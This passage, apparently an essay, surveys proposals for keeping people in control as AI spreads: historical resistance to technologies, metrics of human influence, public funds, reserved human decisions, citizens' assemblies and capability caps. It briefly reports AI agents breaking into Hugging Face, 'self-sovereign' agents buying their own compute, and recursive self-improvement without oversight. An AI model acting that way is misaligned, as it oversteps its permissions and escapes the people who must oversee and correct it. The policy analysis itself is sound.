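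Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, has had more immediate effects. Ortutay and Sanders note that it became prominent in major midterm races. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water. Residents changed the project but didn't stop it, and their objections were mainly about local resources, not about who would control society. Reuters reported in November that, after the Democrats won the midterms, some investors worried that construction would slow ("Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year"). These investors evidently thought voters still had some influence, but the election result doesn't show that people voted on AI.

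Unions have won more specific protections. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days. Their new contract barred studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it, but allowed writers to use it if the studio agreed. The strike shows that workers can set terms for a technology before it displaces them, though in this case studios still needed human writers.

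### What happened with earlier technologies?

The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and mechanisation continued. Farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success. The courts hanged 19 people and transported hundreds to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found evidence that the riots helped reformers win the 1831 election, which led to more people getting the vote. Resistance can therefore matter even when the authorities crush it. But at the time, the authorities still relied on human soldiers and farmers still needed labourers.

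Democracies have sometimes refused a technology outright. Austria finished building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum 50.5% voted against switching it on, and it has never operated. Austrians could refuse fairly easily because they did not yet depend on nuclear power and had plenty of hydroelectric power. Countries have also acted together, agreeing in 1987 to limit chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and eventually phasing most of them out worldwide. That was easier because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. AI also has few leading producers, but a substitute for general intelligence is harder to imagine than substitutes for those chemicals.

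Fossil fuels are a more worrying precedent. Scientific advisers warned President Lyndon Johnson in 1965 that burning them could change the climate, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from these fuels have since more than tripled. People noticed the danger, and in many countries they could vote, sue and protest. But their homes and jobs depended on the fuels, and every country had a reason to wait for others to cut emissions first. AI might create a similar dependence much faster.

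People have broken such a loop before with tobacco, which Kulveit and colleagues use as an example of corporate influence. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Researchers established the harm, former employees exposed what companies had known, states sued, and legislators raised taxes and restricted smoking. This took decades, and smoking still kills hundreds of thousands of Americans each year. The tobacco companies could not replace the scientists, witnesses, lawyers and officials who opposed them, but AI companies may eventually be able to supply much of the work those people did.

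## What could keep people in control, and how could it be measured?

Nobody publishes a figure for human influence comparable to the number of smokers, which campaigners against smoking could use to measure their progress. A government that tried to protect human influence would therefore struggle to tell whether its policies were working.

### How much is AI doing?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the share of widely consumed culture that humans make.

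National accounts don't list AI separately, but statisticians could estimate its share of output from what firms and households spend on it. A low share would not show that AI had little influence. Electricity makes up only a few per cent of output in rich countries, yet hardly any business could run without it. If competition made AI very cheap, its share might fall even as firms came to depend on it more.

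Data on company decisions are scarcer. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, but not which decisions it makes. Board minutes record who approved a merger, but they don't show how many alternatives an AI system had discarded before the directors met. Executives might also exaggerate AI's role to impress investors, or play it down after a decision goes wrong.

Culture is easier to measure, at least where people stream it, but the result depends heavily on what researchers count. On Deezer, AI-generated music's share of uploads is many times its share of listening. Neither figure includes songs that people wrote with AI's help, or measures how much software determines which human-made songs people hear.

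All three indicators measure what AI does, not what people have lost. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that someone who has AI write all her code isn't necessarily disempowered, since she may be able to build things she never could before. One reader compares such tools to musical instruments, which let people make sounds their voices can't. The post suggests supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, such as interviews with AI users. It also suggests trying formal measures of power, but cautions that they may be unsuitable as goals for an AI system. An AI with such a goal might, for example, give her a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons, which would not give her much power.

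### Can people still say no?

How often officials reject AI advice is a more direct measure of democratic control. Few governments publish this, but some figures exist for an older algorithm in Poland. From 2014, job centres there used it to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1% of cases, reportedly because they lacked time, feared their supervisors or thought the computer was objective. The government abandoned the system in 2019, after the constitutional court ruled against it.

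A low rejection rate may also mean that the advice is good, and managers could raise the rate by telling staff to reject one recommendation in ten. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux therefore recommends tracking several trends together, including rejections, how much time people have to decide, and whether an AI system handles one task or many.

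There are clearer records of citizens' ability to overturn decisions. In recent years, British tribunals have decided roughly two-thirds of appeals over the main disability benefit in the claimant's favour. Officials made most of the original decisions, but the same figures would be useful for automated ones. A high success rate is hard to interpret, though, because it shows both that appeals work and that the first decision is often wrong. It also leaves out people who never appealed.

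It is harder to measure whether people understand a decision. The Netherlands has a public register of the algorithms its government uses, but it doesn't show whether anyone can understand them. Researchers could ask people who had lost a benefit why they lost it and what would have changed the decision, then compare their answers with their case files.

### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux propose a more general measure in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation. The measure is based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a matter if they agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux suggest tracking how large minimal coalitions are, who belongs to them, and how they are distributed.

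Suppose a five-member planning committee decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition. There are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems replace the human members one at a time.

| Members | All-human groups | Mixed groups | All-AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 humans | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 humans, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 humans, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 humans, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |

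The size of the minimal coalition stays the same, so measuring it would miss how quickly the composition changes. The first replacement removes six of the ten ways people could decide without an AI system's agreement, and the third removes the last one.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. If the three AI members in the last row were copies of one AI system and always agreed, the committee would in effect have reached that state, even though its two human members would still attend and vote. An absolute monarchy would also be in that state, so it also matters who is in the coalition.

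Real institutions rarely have such clear membership. The table would also look the same if software had chosen which applications the committee saw. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as a separate way of losing control. An auditor might detect it by asking a second team to draw up its own options for a random sample of decisions and comparing them with the options the committee was given.

Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. A benefits office could try processing claims without its software for a week, much as a hospital tests its generators. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decisions. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues aim to measure how much power different groups have to shape AI.

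### Owning the machines

Drago and Laine offer one of the fullest plans for keeping people in control. Their first step is to avert AI catastrophes, with defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a disaster could lead governments to take powers they would never give back. The second is to diffuse AI widely, so that ordinary people can still earn a living with it. The third is to democratise institutions, for example through campaign finance reform. They doubt that these reforms would last without the second step.

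Drago and Laine suggest a public fund for a time when many people produce little of economic value. The fund would own part of the most automated companies and be required to pay citizens a fixed percentage. Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal-scale policy overhaul to prepare America for superintelligence* reports that OpenAI proposed a similar Public Wealth Fund for Americans in April 2026. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called OpenAI's paper a real improvement on its earlier ones, but he also pointed to OpenAI executives' involvement in a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies.

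A fund that only paid people would restore their income but not their influence, and might leave them dependent on the government that ran it. Norway's oil fund also has influence over companies. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, votes at thousands of company meetings a year and refuses to invest in tobacco producers. It invests only abroad, so a country with no AI companies could copy it and buy shares in foreign ones, ideally before they became too expensive.

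However, Norwegians influence these votes only through the politicians who set the fund's rules. If a government stopped answering to its voters, owning much of the AI industry through such a fund would make that government even more powerful.

Seats on company boards would give people influence that doesn't depend on the government. In German companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers have elected half the supervisory board since 1976, though the chair usually represents the shareholders and can break a tie. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied a weaker rule that gives workers a third of the seats. A 1994 reform ended this rule for newly founded stock corporations. Companies under the rule did not pay higher wages than those without it and, if anything, invested more. Board seats therefore need not make a company uncompetitive, but a third of the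 votes may not change much. An AI company with hardly any employees would have to give the seats to someone else, perhaps customers or citizens chosen by lot.

Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as directors or senior executives. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, already requires every director to be human, but a director could still do no more than approve what the company's AI recommends.

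Competition would put more pressure on some forms of ownership than on others. A fund that collected dividends and rarely objected would hardly slow its companies down. But if the owners voted for slower automation, their companies might lose business to rivals abroad, which would reduce the dividends that citizens lived on.

### Making human work worth more

Ownership would matter less if people's work kept its value. Drago and Laine want companies to build AI that complements workers rather than agents that replace them. For instance, a small furniture maker could adapt a model to its designs and knowledge of local customers without sharing that data with larger firms. Cheap open models would help, as would interfaces that let people steer AI quickly and closely.

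When they wrote in April 2025, the fastest-growing AI start-up was Cursor, a coding tool that they said put the human "firmly in the driver's seat". They expected people working with AI to outperform AI alone for at least a few years. By late 2026, agents often completed day-long software jobs without human direction, so programmers may not stay in control for long. Workers who correct an AI tool may also be producing the data used to train AI that replaces them.

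Drago and Laine admit that such tools are not a permanent fix and could widen the gap between the most talented people and everyone else. But they argue that temporary solutions can still be worth pursuing, because a few more years would give voters time to organise and let more people acquire skills and property in the new economy.

This approach preserves influence as well as income, because employers who need workers have to listen to them. But employers will generally buy whatever does the job most cheaply. Governments could at least stop taxing workers more heavily than the machines that replace them. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more, but software and equipment at only about 5%. Equal rates would help people who cost slightly more to employ than a machine, but not people whose work AI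 could do for a hundredth of the cost.

Some demand for human work might survive however good AI became. In Berruezo (2026), *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, Ball suggests that dealing with another human being might become a luxury. If so, some people could earn a living by selling human company. But unless wealth were widely shared, they would depend on a few rich customers and have little bargaining power.

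### Decisions reserved for people

Governments could also require that people make certain decisions, even if AI would make them faster or better. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum human presence in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. Lazar and Cuéllar would reserve agenda-setting and the final choice for people.

The European Union already has a rule of this kind. Since 2018 people there have had the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a purely automated decision that significantly affects them. Courts have made it harder for companies to avoid the rule by adding a human signature. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the German credit-rating firm SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same year a Dutch appeal court found that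 Uber's human checks on some decisions to remove drivers were little more than symbolic. In both cases the judges considered effective influence as well as formal authority.

Reserving decisions for people has drawbacks, which grow as AI improves. Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI's role as stopgaps, which weaken if others do not adopt them. Requiring human judges for small claims may only slow a country's courts, but requiring human approval for every movement of its air defences could lead to its defeat in a war.

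Even rivals might keep reserving some decisions for people. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check that the other is keeping to this, but each has a good reason to do so anyway, since a software error could start a war that destroyed both. Few other decisions give rivals such a good reason to keep people in control when they can't easily check on each other.

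Ball's Strategic Futures team at OpenAI is working on how institutions should change more broadly. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) shares the worry that states could soon collect revenue and use force without most people's cooperation, and thinks voting could continue while people lost control. Ball borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who helped write the US Constitution and doubted that written limits would restrain people with power. Like Madison, Ball wants several centres of power that can check one another. He does not want power spread as thinly as possible, because any malicious individual might then be able to harm millions.

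One of the team's principles is that any high-stakes AI action affecting bystanders must be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation under human control. This would help with agents that nobody controls. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Ball has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power.

Under the principle, an injured bystander would know whom to sue, but the person held responsible might have had no real part in the decision. Ball also wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, and acknowledges that the principles are in tension. The principles are aims that have not yet been turned into designs a legislature could test. Ball works for one of the companies whose power such a system would have to check.

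### Appeals and citizens' assemblies

A right of appeal lets people challenge automated government decisions, but sometimes it gives them influence only over their own cases. Australia's Robodebt scheme used averaged income data to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled several times that the method was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor changed the method, and because the tribunal did not publish these rulings, other claimants could not learn from them. The scheme went on until late 2019, when a case reached the federal court.

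Governments could avoid a repeat by publishing such rulings and requiring officials to recheck every similar case after a successful appeal. Software reduces the work, since it can apply a correction to thousands of files at once. Drago and Laine also want faster courts and legislatures, because a government that uses AI could otherwise act long before anyone could stop it.

People cannot use appeals to decide what the rules should be. In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Vergne supports Drago and Laine's programme but thinks it relies too much on elected bodies, which are slow and exposed to lobbying. He proposes permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot. Separate panels would consider AI safety, the economy and people's rights, and another panel would resolve conflicts between them. Members could use AI to translate expert evidence and find counter-arguments.

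The best-known trial for this purpose is France's climate convention of 2019–20, in which 150 people met over seven long weekends and made 149 proposals. Vergne says more than 60% are now policy, but the figure depends on how you count proposals the government weakened. In 2021 the members gave the government's response an average of 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's assembly had a clearer effect. In 2017 its 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the following year.

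The difference is that Ireland's politicians put the question to a binding vote, whereas France's could choose which proposals to accept. An advisory assembly has influence when a government already wants to listen. Members chosen by lot are harder to lobby in advance than career politicians, but they depend on whoever selects their experts and, in Vergne's plan, on AI systems to explain the evidence. Assemblies should hold up fairly well under competitive pressure, since they cost little and don't have to approve every decision. They would find it harder to keep up with AI, because the French convention took about nine months.

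### Assistants that leave people in charge

Companies could train AI assistants to strengthen their users' judgement. An assistant might give hints, or ask what the user thinks before it answers. If a user asks whether she should leave her husband, it might decline to say and instead help her work out what she wants. In the Turkish school experiment, an ordinary chatbot harmed pupils' later exam results, but one that gave hints largely avoided this. Boudreaux does something similar without a special assistant, writing down his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

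Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a "study mode" that guides students with questions, but they can switch it off whenever they want the answer. Competition makes this hard to fix. Claude users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions, so a company whose assistant pushed back might lose customers to a company whose assistant didn't. Schools and employers may be more willing to buy an assistant that pushes back, because they want their students and staff to become more capable and can choose the settings for them.

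Since January 2026, California has required companies that offer companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. Companies can easily comply, but a lonely teenager probably already knows that the chatbot is not a person.

Better judgement gives people little power if institutions ignore them, so several writers also propose AI agents that each act for one person. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. Drago and Laine propose that each agent learn its owner's judgement, tastes and local knowledge in detail, then earn money for her. The state would tax her income rather than the agent's activity, so the state would still depend on citizens for tax revenue.

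This plan aims to restore both income and influence, but it works only if her judgement keeps adding value. If clients will pay $50 a day for the work of an agent that knows her taste and $40 for a standard one, her contribution is worth $10 a day. If standard agents improve until clients can't tell the difference, her contribution is worth nothing, and anyone with enough computers can offer the same service. Rich people could also afford more and better agents.

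The agent's loyalty is a separate problem, since the company that trains the agent can change that loyalty overnight. Lawyers can lose their licence for secretly working against a client, and legislators could impose a similar duty of loyalty on companies that sell agents. Customers would also need a way to move their agent, with everything it had learned about them, to another company. A loyalty rule might survive competition better than most rules, because few people would knowingly choose an agent that worked for someone else.

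### Slowing or capping AI

All of these measures would be easier to put in place if AI improved more slowly. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposed hard limits on the computation used to train or run an AI system, so that developers would concentrate on AI that people can understand and control. No country has such a cap. The European Union imposes extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, but it does not forbid them.

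By late 2026 the leading companies were asking for limits. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed "for much longer". OpenAI had paused parts of its development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

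On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a limit, pass it only once they had adequate safeguards, and then do the same for the next limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

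The proposed yardstick came from Pachocki, who had suggested it a week or so earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and its logarithm is called the loss. Researchers measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

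Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could easily game it. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could keep improving their models without crossing the limit.

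Perplexity is also a poor measure for limiting AI relative to people. In 2022 the AI researcher Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans did, although those models were much worse than people at almost everything else. AI therefore matched people on this measure long ago, and we can learn little from that about who is in control.

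Dario Amodei prefers legislation. His proposed principles, as listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include required risk assessments, audits, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. They also include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Kaplan likewise writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

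A cap agreed by only a few companies would leave the others free to overtake them. AI companies rarely share loss figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have now published some, but outsiders can't easily check them. Inspectors could verify a limit on computation more easily, because large data centres are hard to hide. But better algorithms would let companies do more with the same computation, so the limit would have to keep falling.

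Drago and Laine object that whoever enforces a cap becomes very powerful. Their example is a plan by the campaign group PauseAI for a global authority that could decide who trains large models, even over the objections of individual countries. PauseAI concedes that centralising AI might make a takeover more dangerous. A treaty with narrow limits and inspectors from rival countries would concentrate less power, but it would need those rivals to agree.

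A cap also would not restore the income or influence people have already lost, and it would leave in place simpler systems such as Australia's care algorithm.
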